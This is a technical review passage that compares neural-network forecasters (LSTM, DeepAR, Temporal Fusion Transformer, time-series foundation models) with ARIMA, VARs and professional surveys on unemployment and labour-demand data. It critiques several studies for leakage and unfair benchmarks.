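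The forecaster also scales the data, because large inputs push the gates to 0 or 1, where the S-curve is almost flat and training makes little progress. A common method subtracts the lowest value in the training data and divides by the range. If the training data run from 1948 to 2019, the US unemployment rate lies between 2.5% and 10.8%, so a rate of 4.2% becomes 1.7 / 8.3 = 0.20. The 14.8% of April 2020 becomes 1.48, far above the training maximum of 1. Cook and Smalter Hall note that scaling is easy for a rate and harder for a series that keeps growing, such as nominal GDP. Payroll employment is hard to scale for the same reason.

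Training then changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the examples. If it goes on long enough, a network with thousands of weights starts to fit noise. In early stopping, the researcher holds back some data for validation, checks the error on that data after each pass and keeps the weights that gave the lowest error.

Stopping training early has an effect similar to the shrinkage econometricians use. If a linear regression has one coefficient that starts at zero, and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the least-squares estimate, the coefficient reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of that estimate after ten steps. Stopping there turns an estimate of 0.30 into about 0.20, much as a Bayesian prior centred on zero would. For this reason, advocates of networks argue that a trained network is less flexible than its number of weights implies. Dropout, which ignores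 the outputs of randomly chosen units at each training step, restrains the network further.

Stock and Watson found that the forecasts depend on the random starting weights, so researchers train the network many times and average the results. If the run-to-run errors are independent, averaging 30 runs cuts their variance to a thirtieth. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the runs share, such as missing the start of a recession.

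### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

Cook and Smalter Hall compared their networks with a linear model and with the human forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the survey in the fourth quarter of 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter, participants forecast the unemployment rate and other series for the current quarter and the next four, and the headline forecast is the median. The public database doesn't link forecasts to names, which removes a motive for making extreme predictions to attract publicity. Croushore and Stark (2019), in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, call the survey "the gold standard" for comparing forecasting models.

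The 32 economists who answered the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) gave a median forecast of 4.3% for the fourth-quarter unemployment rate. The October and November rates were 4.1% and 4.0%.

The survey is hard to beat partly because its participants have recent information. They reply around the middle of the quarter, when they already know the unemployment rate for its first month. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that this release is one of the two that most affect their short-term forecasts. Participants can also consider layoff announcements and policy changes that a model's data don't include. Taking the median cancels some of their individual mistakes.

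Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, evaluated the survey's forecasts between 1985 and 2007. The hardest benchmark to beat was a direct autoregression with monthly data (DARM), which has a separate linear equation for each horizon and uses the latest monthly unemployment rates as well as past quarterly averages.

| Quarters ahead | SPF's RMSE (points) | RMSFE ratio to persistence | RMSFE ratio to DARM |
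|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The SPF's advantage was statistically significant at the 5% level in every comparison. DARM is the fairer benchmark, because knowing the first month of the quarter accounts for much of the gain over persistence.

The SPF has done less well in other tests. The Cleveland Fed found that the SPF and the other forecasts and models it examined performed very poorly in the Great Recession until the recovery began. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) reports that the SPF struggled to beat an autoregression on unemployment at short horizons in pre-pandemic data.

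### The Kansas City Fed study

Cook and Smalter Hall trained their networks on the US unemployment rate from 1963 to 1996, a period with five recessions, and tested them on 1997 to 2015, which had two. They used no other data source and didn't add other countries' data or simulated series to the training set. Each example held the previous 36 monthly rates, their month-to-month changes and the changes in those changes. Monthly figures gave them around 400 examples, three times as many as quarterly figures would have, and they set aside every tenth one for validation.

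They compared four designs:

- a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next;
- a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series to detect shapes such as a trough;
- an LSTM followed by fully connected layers;
- an encoder-decoder made of two LSTMs.

They built a separate version of each design for each of five horizons and trained every version 30 times, 600 networks in all. The table gives each version's mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over its 30 runs.

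| Months ahead | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM | Encoder-decoder | DARM | Average SPF participant | SPF median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.135 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.273 | 0.184 | 0.328 | 0.271 | 0.231 |
| 6 | 0.441 | 0.483 | 0.473 | 0.305 | 0.493 | 0.412 | 0.357 |
| 9 | 0.638 | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.461 | 0.658 | 0.568 | 0.503 |
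| 12 | 0.870 | 1.116 | 1.017 | 0.620 | 0.907 | 0.720 | 0.630 |

The encoder-decoder had the lowest error at every horizon. Its error was 56% lower than the SPF median's for the current quarter, 20% lower at three months and 2% lower at twelve months. Cook and Smalter Hall report error reductions of up to 89% relative to the average participant, but the largest in their table is 67%.

The plain LSTM did much worse. It beat DARM up to six months ahead but lost to it at nine and twelve. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation at twelve months of 0.21 points across the 30 runs, compared with 0.006 for the encoder-decoder. A run one standard deviation better than average would have had an error of 0.81 and beaten DARM comfortably, so a researcher who trained the network only once could have reported either a clear win or a clear loss.

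Cook and Smalter Hall also combined the 30 runs of each design, using a simple linear network to weight them. This cut the LSTM's error at twelve months to 0.900, about the same as DARM's, but hardly changed the encoder-decoder's error because its runs were nearly identical. They do not say which data they used to fit the weights.

The encoder-decoder's forecasts also turned earlier than the SPF's around the Great Recession. Unemployment reached its low in the first quarter of 2007. The encoder-decoder's three-month forecasts, after smoothing, reached their low in the same quarter, and the SPF's reached theirs two quarters later. At twelve months, the encoder-decoder's low came four quarters late and the SPF's came six quarters late. A persistence forecast for a year ahead would also have turned about four quarters late, so the encoder-decoder's earlier turn at that horizon doesn't show that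 it anticipated the recession. It did better at the peak, where its twelve-month forecasts turned one quarter late and the SPF's turned three quarters late.

Cook and Smalter Hall ran no significance test, and a 2% lead over nineteen years with overlapping forecasts could easily be due to chance. The test period also includes the Great Recession, when the SPF did badly, so that one episode may account for much of the lead.

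The validation months fell between training months, so each validation example shared nearly all its inputs with neighbouring training examples, and an overfitted network could still have scored well on it. This makes early stopping a weaker safeguard against overfitting, although the test period was separate.

The current-quarter results are the hardest to interpret. An average error of 0.044 points is small for a rate whose monthly change has a standard error of about 0.13 points from sampling alone. A network could hardly be that accurate about a month it had no data for, so the inputs probably included part of the quarter. Cook and Smalter Hall do not say how much. If the inputs covered more than the one month that SPF participants had, the networks had an advantage.

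They also trained and tested on the latest revised data, while the SPF participants had only the figures available at the time. They considered this harmless because revisions to the unemployment rate are small, averaging 0.09 points. But the average revision is twice the encoder-decoder's current-quarter error, though it matters much less for forecasts a year ahead.

The study only partly supports the claim that networks free the forecaster from choosing a specification. All four designs beat DARM at three and six months, but at twelve months their errors ranged from 0.62 to 1.12. Cook and Smalter Hall acknowledge that design choices matter far more when training data are scarce, as they are for anyone forecasting from one country's unemployment rate.

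### Later tests

The code that Cook and Smalter Hall posted will not run without changes and additional data, and no replication of the encoder-decoder result appears to have been published.

The closest follow-up came from one of the two researchers, Smalter Hall. His *Machine Learning Approaches to Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2018) forecast US unemployment with an elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. He trained it on 138 FRED-MD series from 1959 onwards and forecast month by month from July 1988 to April 2017. The benchmarks included an autoregression and the Blue Chip consensus, a monthly survey of business economists.

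| Months ahead | Elastic net | Blue Chip | Autoregression | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

These are average absolute errors in percentage points. The elastic net's lead over Blue Chip was statistically significant at horizons of up to fifteen months, and its forecasts identified turning points about five months earlier on average. Its errors are close to the encoder-decoder's 0.184 at three months and 0.620 at twelve, but the test periods differ, so these figures can't establish which model is better. The elastic net's results do show that a linear model with more data can achieve gains like those Cook and Smalter Hall obtained from a network with one series.

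A fairer test gives both kinds of model the same data. Kreiner's undergraduate thesis, *Can Machine Learning on Economic Data Better Forecast the Unemployment Rate?* (2019), did this for forecasts one year ahead from 2001 to 2018. It used a large public collection of economic series to train a neural network and a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero. Both models beat the SPF, and the network did so by a larger margin. The network did best when its training period grew over time instead of moving forward at a fixed length.

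More recent comparisons are less favourable to networks. In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, neural networks improved on an autoregression by an average of 19% for unemployment two quarters ahead, compared with 13% for the SPF. But a model that combines decision trees with linear terms improved on the autoregression by 50%. *Unemployment Dynamics Forecasting with Machine Learning Regression Models* (2025) found an LSTM no better than a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and attributed this to the small sample and the smoothness of the unemployment rate.

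## The case for networks trained on many series at once

The case for linear models rests largely on how little data one country provides. Some researchers therefore argue that a neural network should learn from hundreds or thousands of related series instead of one. In *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, Fen and Undavia (2022) attribute the past success of linear models to scarce data rather than to a better fit with how economies work. They forecast US GDP, using unemployment as one of three inputs. Adding 49 other countries raised their training observations from 211 to 2,581. With the larger dataset, a recurrent network with about 17,000 weights and an automated search over machine-learning models both beat the economic models in the comparison, including vector autoregressions (VARs).

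The US unemployment rate on its own may be too short a series even to rank forecasting models. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a test of ten models on the 933 monthly rates from January 1948 to September 2025, with forecasts from April 2010 onwards. The jump in unemployment in 2020 dominated the errors, and Diebold–Mariano tests for differences in accuracy gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.35. A procedure that discards models until the rest are statistically indistinguishable from the best kept all ten.

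### Global and local models

An ARIMA model is local, because the forecaster estimates separate coefficients for each series. A global model has one set of weights for all the series:

local: forecast for series i = f(past of series i; θᵢ)

global: forecast for series i = f(past of series i; θ)

Monthly unemployment rates for US states start in January 1976, which gives about 600 observations per state. An LSTM with 32 units has 4,352 weights, so one trained on a single state would have about seven weights for every observation. A global LSTM of the same size, trained on all 50 states, could learn the same number of weights from about 30,000 observations.

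A global model also differs from a VAR. A VAR of the fifty states uses every state's past to forecast each state, so even with one lag it has 2,550 coefficients. A basic global model forecasts Ohio from Ohio's past alone and uses the other states' data only to learn the weights.

Pooling helps if the series behave alike and each one is short. Suppose the autoregressive coefficient φ averages 0.4 across 44 countries, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between countries. With 29 annual observations, a country's own estimate has a standard error of about 0.17. Pooling all 1,276 observations estimates the average to within about 0.03, if the countries are independent. The pooled estimate misses a typical country's true coefficient by about 0.10, mostly because countries differ, but it is still more accurate than the country's own estimate. Once a country has about 80 observations, its own estimate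 becomes more accurate. By this reasoning, pooling should help least with long series such as the monthly US unemployment rate.

Advocates of global networks reply that a network can learn from all the series without applying the same rule to each. Its inputs can include the name of the state or industry, and the recent history shows whether a series is smooth or erratic, so the network can respond to each kind differently. Fen and Undavia found that flexible models gained more from pooling than simple ones did.

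A harder problem is that related series share the same shocks. If the unexpected changes in any two states had a correlation of 0.5, averaging over fifty states would be only about as precise as averaging over two independent ones. Data from fifty states in the 2008 recession are therefore closer to evidence from one recession than from fifty. Countries vary more in the timing of their downturns, but Hashem Pesaran and Ron Smith argued in 1995 that a coefficient pooled across countries is an average that may describe no actual country. Fen and Undavia reply that the average still forecasts well. When they left the target country out of the training data, their models kept about 80% of the gain from pooling.

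### DeepAR

Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) developed DeepAR at Amazon for problems such as forecasting demand for individual products. DeepAR is a global recurrent network that outputs a probability distribution. They reported that it was about 15% more accurate than earlier methods on several real datasets.

Each month, the LSTM takes in the previous value of the series and any other inputs, such as the calendar month, and updates its output h(t). Two small equations then turn h(t) into the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for that month:

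μ(t) = a·h(t) + b

σ(t) = log(1 + exp(c·h(t) + d))

The second formula keeps the standard deviation positive. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed values as likely as possible under these distributions. For an observed value y, this amounts to minimising

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + 0.92

summed over all months and all series. Suppose the network forecasts a rise of 0.04 points in the unemployment rate and the actual rise is 0.20. With a σ of 0.15, the loss is −0.41. With a σ of 0.05, which is far too confident, it is 3.04, and with a vague σ of 0.5 it is 0.28. Training therefore penalises both overconfidence and vagueness, so the network has to learn how uncertain its forecasts are as well as where to centre them.

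*Can time series forecasting be automated?* (2024) lists the alternatives to the normal distribution: a negative binomial distribution for counts, a beta distribution for values between 0 and 1, a Bernoulli distribution for yes-or-no outcomes, and mixtures of several distributions. In labour-market data, the beta distribution would suit an unemployment rate written as a fraction, and the negative binomial would suit monthly vacancies in a small occupation, where there may be three or none.

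Global models also have to handle series of very different sizes. California has about 18 million payroll jobs and Wyoming about 300,000. DeepAR divides each series by its own average before feeding it to the network, then multiplies the forecast by that average.

To forecast several months ahead, DeepAR draws random values and feeds them back in. Suppose the unemployment rate has just risen to 4.1% and the distribution for the next change has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The program randomly draws a change of, say, 0.14, which puts the rate at 4.24%. It then feeds 0.14 into the network as if it were data, gets a distribution for the second month, draws again and continues for twelve months. Repeating this produces a few hundred possible paths. Their median can serve as the forecast, and the range that holds the middle 80% of them shows the uncertainty. Forecasters can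 also use the paths to estimate probabilities that involve several months together, such as the chance that unemployment stays above 5% for half a year.

DeepAR can compound its mistakes, as can a VAR that feeds its own forecasts back in. The network receives the true previous value in training but its own sampled forecasts in forecasting, so an early bias can carry through the rest of the forecast path.

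DeepAR can work with gaps in the data, such as the missing US unemployment rate for October 2025, so the forecaster doesn't have to interpolate. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) describes how the model leaves missing values out of the training loss, marks them with an extra input and fills the gaps with its own current estimates.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

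*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Bryan Lim and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network that can take three kinds of input: fixed facts about a series, such as its state or industry; past observations, such as unemployment and vacancies; and values known in advance, such as the calendar month.

The first step is variable selection. Each month, a small network gives each input a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If unemployment, vacancies and wages score 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The weights can change from month to month, so vacancies might count for more when they are falling quickly.

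The selected inputs pass to an LSTM encoder-decoder, the same kind of design that did best in Cook and Smalter Hall's study. The encoder processes the past and the decoder processes the known future inputs. The network also makes four summaries of the fixed facts about each series, as described in *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution* (2026), which applies the network to simulations. One summary guides variable selection, two set the LSTM's starting state, and the fourth adds the fixed information to the decoder's output. A global model can therefore start from a different state for Michigan than for Texas.

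The next step, attention, lets the network draw directly on any past month. In an LSTM, information from two years ago has to survive 24 updates of the cell state. Attention compares the current month with every past month, scores each pair and applies softmax to the scores. The result is an average of the past months that gives the most weight to those with the highest scores. In the standard notation,

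attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q holds the current months' side of the comparison, K holds the past months' side, V holds the information to average and d is the length of the vectors under comparison. Training sets the weights that produce all three.

The averaging depends on the current situation, as an invented example shows. Suppose unemployment changed by 0, +0.3 and +0.1 points in three past months, and each score is half the product of the current change and the past one, both in tenths of a point. If unemployment has just risen by 0.2 points, the scores are 0, 3 and 1, and the weights are 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. If unemployment hasn't changed, all the scores are 0 and each month gets a weight of one third. The network has the same fitted parameters in both cases, but it relies mainly on the month with the sharp rise only when unemployment is rising. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From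 Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, contrast this with a VAR, which applies the same coefficient to a given lag whatever has happened recently.

The network repeats the comparison in several parallel "heads", which can pick out different patterns. In most such networks, each head averages different information. Lim and colleagues made all the heads average the same information, so that a researcher can average their attention weights and see which past months mattered for a forecast. Chen and Wang warn that attention weights describe how a model combines its inputs but do not test whether one series helps to predict another.

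Finally, the network produces forecasts for all horizons at once, with no sampling. For each horizon it gives several quantiles, typically the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Training uses the quantile loss, which for a quantile q and a forecast f is

q × (y − f) if the outcome y is above the forecast

(1 − q) × (f − y) if it is below

For the 90th percentile of the unemployment rate, a forecast of 4.3% has a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 if the rate turns out to be 4.5%, while a forecast of 4.7% has a loss of only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The average loss is lowest when nine outcomes in ten fall below the forecast. Separate quantiles for each month don't include how the months relate to each other, so the chance that unemployment stays high for half a year can be calculated from DeepAR's paths but not from these quantiles.

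In their 2019 tests, Lim and colleagues included ARIMA on two of the simpler datasets, electricity use and road traffic, and took its scores from earlier work. Both datasets have strong daily and weekly cycles and thousands of hourly readings, so success on them is little evidence that a model would forecast seasonally adjusted unemployment well.

### Time-series foundation models

A DeepAR user still has to collect related series and train the network. Time-series foundation models come already trained, so they can forecast a new series from its history without any change to their weights. Chen and Wang compare this zero-shot forecasting to a language model continuing a text. Zero-shot forecasting is most attractive for short series such as US job openings.

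Most of these models are transformers, which rely on attention and have no recurrent part. Early transformers for forecasting treated every observation as a separate item, and Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed that a simple linear model, DLinear, matched or beat them on standard tests. Many later designs group observations into patches. PatchTST, an influential example, might divide 48 months of history into five overlapping patches covering months 1–16, 9–24, 17–32, 25–40 and 33–48. Attention then compares 25 pairs of patches instead of 2,304 pairs of months, and a patch can contain a rise or a trough, which a single month cannot.

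Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai use patches. Amazon's original Chronos instead sorts scaled values into numbered bins and predicts the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. The bins limit its precision because it treats all values in a bin as the same.

Many of these networks put each window on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then reverse the step on the forecast. A payroll total of 158 million and an unemployment rate of 4% both become numbers near zero. This avoids the problem that arises when an LSTM is scaled to the range of its training data and payrolls grow beyond it. However, a rise from 4.0% to 4.5% can look identical to a rise from 9.0% to 9.5%, although unemployment has much more room to fall from 9%. Chen and Wang make the related point that a network cannot learn long-run relationships between series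 if data preparation has removed them.

According to Carriero and colleagues, the second version of Moirai was trained on 27 billion observations from nine fields, while the US unemployment and payroll series together have about 2,000. Developers also add synthetic series, such as the random mixtures of trends, smooth fluctuations and seasonal cycles used to train Chronos. Economists can use synthetic data to supply extra recessions. Carriero and colleagues adapt MACROCAST with simulated series, repeating the simulation and retraining at every forecast date using only that date's data vintage. But a network trained on simulated recessions can learn only the dynamics in the simulating models, which are mostly linear.

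The best evidence that pretraining works comes from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks from many fields. Chen and Wang computed each model's quantile loss (lower is better) relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last seasonal cycle.

| Model | Type | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 1.000 |
| AutoARIMA | Local, linear | 0.912 |
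| DeepAR | Global, recurrent | 0.853 |
| DLinear | Linear network | 0.846 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Foundation model | 0.516 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Foundation model | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 0.485 |

Chronos-2's loss is 47% lower than AutoARIMA's. DeepAR's is only 6% lower, so most of the gain comes from the foundation models. The developers report no leakage from the test data, but Chen and Wang point out that nobody has independently audited all the training data. The benchmark also covers far more than economic statistics. Moirai beat persistence and ARIMA on quarterly GDP growth at several horizons in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).

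Like ARIMA, most foundation models have the weakness that they use a single series and no other information, according to *$t_0$* (2026), the report on a new foundation model. The larger version of t0, with 256 million weights, also applies attention across series, so it can use past and known future values of other indicators.

### Regions, states and countries

Researchers tried pooled networks on labour data well before DeepAR. Regional employment data suited them because West Germany has more than 300 districts, each with a short record. *Developments in Regional Labour Markets in Germany* (2005) compared several small networks with the generalised method of moments (GMM), a standard way to estimate one regression across many regions. It concluded that networks could capture complex patterns across regions and give reliable short-term forecasts. Roberto Patuelli, Aura Reggiani, Peter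 Nijkamp and colleagues extended this work, in some versions choosing the network's design with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and mutates candidate designs. The GMM regressions were linear but also pooled the regions, so the 2005 comparison doesn't show whether either method would beat a separate ARIMA model for each district.

*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network Models for Forecasting and Quantifying Uncertainty* tests a recurrent network, BAST-RNN, on unemployment in all twelve Midwestern states. The researchers trained it on monthly rates from January 1976 to May 2008 and forecast six months ahead for December 2008 to June 2014. To prevent overfitting, they used Bayesian priors that push most of the network's weights close to zero. These priors are similar to the Minnesota prior, except that their default is no effect.

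BAST-RNN had a root mean squared error of 0.78 points, against 0.93 for a linear model of the twelve states. Two other nonlinear models did worse than the linear one, at 0.95 and 0.98, so nonlinearity alone didn't help, and the constraints on the network may have mattered as much as its flexibility. All four models forecast the rise in unemployment in early 2009 poorly. The study has no persistence or ARIMA benchmark for unemployment, and its 67 test months cover only one recession and its aftermath.

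*Forecasting Unemployment Rate for Multiple Countries Using a New Method* (Aljinbaz and Al Rahhal, 2024) reports a much less favourable result from pooling 44 countries. It uses annual World Bank data from 1991 onwards. It splits each country's record into windows of three years plus a target year, giving 1,276 examples up to 2022, and holds back 2023 as the final test. Three of its four models are networks that could draw on 153 indicators, from GDP to birth rates. The fourth is a linear regression on the last three unemployment rates, with the same coefficients for every country.

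| Model | RMSE, validation (points) | RMSE, 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, all indicators | 1.22 | 1.75 |
| Five networks combined by a regression | 1.26 | 1.73 |
| Network, 83 selected indicators | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Pooled linear regression | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The linear regression's error in 2023 was 63% lower than the best network's. Persistence also beat all three networks, explaining 95.8% of the variance in unemployment rates with an average percentage error of 9.3%. The linear regression's percentage error on the validation data was 10.2%.

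Aljinbaz and Al Rahhal withheld past unemployment from the networks because it is such a strong predictor. Their test therefore shows that, with about 1,000 training examples, more than 450 other inputs can't replace the last unemployment rate. It doesn't show how a pooled network would do with the same inputs as the regression. They also shuffled the windows before training, so a network validated on Spain in 2009 could have been trained on Spain in 2008 and 2010 and on other countries in 2009. Only the 2023 test is free of this overlap, and it consists of 44 forecasts for one calm year.

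### Skills and sectors

The largest labour-market test with both ARIMA and modern networks concerns the demand for skills. For *Job-SDF*, Chen, Qin and colleagues collected millions of Chinese online job advertisements from January 2021 to December 2023 and counted how many listed each of 2,324 skills in each month, split by occupation, region and company. Each forecast used six months of data to predict the next three, and the last six months formed the test set. With only 36 months but thousands of series, the dataset is close to ideal for a global model.

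The table shows six of the benchmark's eighteen models, scored on counts for 14 broad occupations and 521 companies. SegRNN is a recurrent network that processes a series in segments, and FiLM filters out noise before forecasting. The mean absolute error (MAE) is in advertisements per month.

| Model | MAE, occupations | sMAPE, occupations | MAE, companies | sMAPE, companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
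| ARIMA | 20.27 | 35.7% | 1.31 | 20.2% |
| LSTM | 19.05 | 41.4% | 1.35 | 30.3% |
| Transformer | 22.06 | 55.6% | 1.26 | 27.6% |
| SegRNN | 12.28 | 39.8% | 1.01 | 33.1% |
| FiLM | 12.95 | 39.5% | 1.17 | 25.7% |
| PatchTST | 14.91 | 34.7% | 1.01 | 19.9% |

On mean absolute error, ARIMA came ninth of the eighteen for broad occupations, and SegRNN's error was 39% lower than ARIMA's. On sMAPE, however, ARIMA came second to PatchTST at four of the five levels of detail and first at the fifth, broad occupations within regions. It beat the LSTM by a wide margin at every level.

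The two measures disagree because a few skills account for most of the demand. Forecasting 3,000 when the true count is 2,000 gives an absolute error of 1,000, while forecasting 3 when it is 2 gives an absolute error of 1, but the sMAPE is 40% in both cases. SegRNN and FiLM did much better than ARIMA on the popular skills, which dominate the mean absolute error, but worse on the thousands of rare ones. PatchTST was the only one of the six to beat ARIMA on both measures at both levels in the table, though its advantage in sMAPE was never more than about one percentage point.

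Chen and colleagues scored the networks separately on series with a structural break, a lasting change in how the series behaves. For broad occupations, SegRNN's mean absolute error was five times as large on these series, but its sMAPE was almost the same, which suggests that the breaks occurred mostly in high-demand skills. At company level, its sMAPE rose from 33% to 57%. This comparison omits ARIMA, so it doesn't show which kind of model is more accurate on series with breaks. The whole benchmark lacks a persistence forecast, and six months of test data from one country are a narrow basis for ranking eighteen models.

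In *AI-Driven Labor Market Forecasting*, Weng (2026) applied PatchTST to International Labour Organization data on employment in agriculture, industry and services. The network took in 48 periods, in patches of 16, and forecast 4 and 12 periods ahead. Weng reports that the model had a mean absolute error of 0.0103 and explained 99.1% of the variance. Removing attention about doubled the error to 0.0205, and removing the patches raised it to 0.0189.

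These figures give no reason to prefer PatchTST to ARIMA, because Weng ran neither ARIMA nor persistence. The comparison table includes errors for five other models, such as 0.192 for an LSTM, but these come from other papers and are comparable with PatchTST's only if those papers used the same data and units. A high share of explained variance is also easy to achieve with slow-moving series, as persistence did in the 44-country study. Weng also filled gaps in the data with the average of the values before and after, so some inputs contain information from the following period.

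### DeepAR and the Temporal Fusion Transformer on labour data

No published study appears to have tested DeepAR or the Temporal Fusion Transformer against ARIMA or a VAR on unemployment or employment. Papers on labour-market forecasting cite both networks. For example, *Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* (2025), on employment in US industries, describes the Temporal Fusion Transformer in its review of related work. Claims that either network forecasts employment better than linear models are therefore based on results from other fields.

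The closest practical use of DeepAR to labor-market forecasting is at Amazon, where Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues forecast warehouse attendance up to eighteen weeks ahead. Attendance here means the share of scheduled hours that staff actually work. Retraining every week cut the error by 3.9%, which suggests that the patterns kept changing. But each retraining also changed the forecasts somewhat for reasons unrelated to the data, as happened between runs of Cook and Smalter Hall's LSTMs. Averaging the weights of the best versions from a training run reduced this variation by 42%.

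One Amazon warehouse closed for a week and recorded zero attendance, which gave the next forecast an average error of 0.19. When the system treated the zeros as missing values, the error fell to 0.04. This rule works only for temporary disruptions, so Amazon's team assumed that any long run of unusual values was a lasting change and kept it in the data. The finished system was 0.18% more accurate than forecasts that staff had adjusted by hand. The team did not compare it with ARIMA, and attendance at one company is much easier to predict than national employment.

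The data for a proper test already exist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly payrolls for thousands of combinations of state and industry, and a researcher could train DeepAR on all of them and compare it with a separate ARIMA model for each. A fair test would also need a linear model trained on the same pooled data. Pooling cut the errors of Fen and Undavia's autoregressions and VARs by an average of 12%, so if DeepAR beat the separate ARIMA models, the reason might be the extra data and not the network.

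## Do the reported wins of LSTM over ARIMA survive scrutiny?

Several papers report that an LSTM forecasts labour-market series with errors 50% to 80% lower than ARIMA's. Gains that large should raise doubts, because even the Survey of Professional Forecasters beats a good autoregression on unemployment by only about 20%. In most of the papers below, the gap comes largely from how the researchers set up the comparison. It shrinks or vanishes when both models forecast the same months from the same information.

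### Job openings

In the Georgia Tech thesis *Forecasting Labor Demand*, Kim (2025) compared an LSTM with four traditional models on monthly US job openings from January 2001 to December 2020. Kim trained the models on the first 168 months and tested them on the last 72. One of the traditional models was Holt-Winters, which extends a series using its recent level, trend and seasonal pattern. Kim ran each model with one to four lags and averaged the errors.

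| Model | Mean RMSE (thousands of openings) | Mean MAPE | RMSE, three lags | MAPE, three lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 2,216 | 29.5% | 1,992 | 27.1% |
| ARIMA | 1,772 | 24.5% | 1,721 | 23.6% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1,328 | 17.4% | 1,015 | 12.8% |
| Holt-Winters | 1,013 | 10.4% | 788 | 7.8% |
| LSTM | 829 | 11% | 755 | 11% |

The LSTM's RMSE is less than half of ARIMA's. Kim prints the LSTM's MAPE as 0.11, in a column where the other models have figures between 10 and 30. The 0.11 must be a fraction, meaning 11%, because an average error of 0.11% over 72 months could not produce an RMSE above 100,000 openings, and the LSTM's is 829,000.

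On that reading, Holt-Winters has a lower MAPE than the LSTM with two lags (8.1% against 9%) or three lags, and about the same MAPE as the LSTM with four. The two measures can rank the models differently if Holt-Winters was close in most months and far off in a few, and the test period includes the collapse in openings in spring 2020.

The averages also cover different sets of runs, because Kim left out Holt-Winters with one lag as too short to show a seasonal pattern. Over the runs that both models share, with two, three and four lags, the mean RMSE is 844 for the LSTM and 1,013 for Holt-Winters. The LSTM's advantage is 4% with three lags and 27% with four. For Holt-Winters, "lag" seems to mean the length of the seasonal cycle, which is twelve months in a monthly series. So Holt-Winters, the strongest of the traditional models, probably ran with the wrong setting.

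The models also had different inputs. The LSTM could use 20 economic indicators, from retail sales to gasoline stocks. Kim writes that the indicators went into all five models, but the ARIMA equations in the thesis have no terms for them, and Kim elsewhere calls this a weakness of ARIMA. The comparison therefore doesn't separate whether the indicators help from whether a network uses them better than a linear model does. A linear regression on the same 20 indicators, or an LSTM trained on job openings alone, would have separated the two effects. Smalter Hall had already shown with an elastic net how much a linear model can gain from extra data.

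The network is also very large for the amount of data. Its first layer, with 20 inputs and 256 units, has 283,648 weights. All six layers together have about 390,000, or some 2,300 for each training month. Kim left out dropout and similar regularization methods because they made the results worse. The thesis describes no separate validation data, so Kim may have based that choice on the test months.

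### Leakage through imputation and feature selection

Kim filled gaps in the indicators with the next available value, a method called backward filling, which copies information from the future into the past. If the payroll figure for March 2020 were missing, for example, backward filling would put April's loss of about 20 million jobs into March, and a model forecasting April would already have April's figure among its inputs. Forward filling, which repeats the last known value, avoids this.

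In the filled data, printed in the thesis's appendix, crude oil processing is −0.191 in all 168 training months and gasoline stocks are −1.726 throughout. Each value is evidently the series' first real observation, from the end of 2014 or later. Corporate profits stay at 99.9 from January 2001 to April 2010. In all, six of the 20 inputs are constant for at least the first four years.

A network learns nothing from an input that stays constant during training. The weights on that input end up more or less arbitrary, so it adds noise when it starts to vary in the test period. The filling may therefore have hurt the LSTM more than it helped. Either way, the network had far less usable information than "20 indicators" suggests. Some labels are also wrong. The column for the employment-to-population ratio contains values such as 137,778, which is clearly a count of employed people in thousands.

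Feature selection is a more serious leak. Kim used CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, to rank the candidate indicators (318, according to a diagram in the thesis) by how well they predicted job openings, and kept the best 20. Kim describes this step before any split into training and test data, so the ranking apparently used the test months too.

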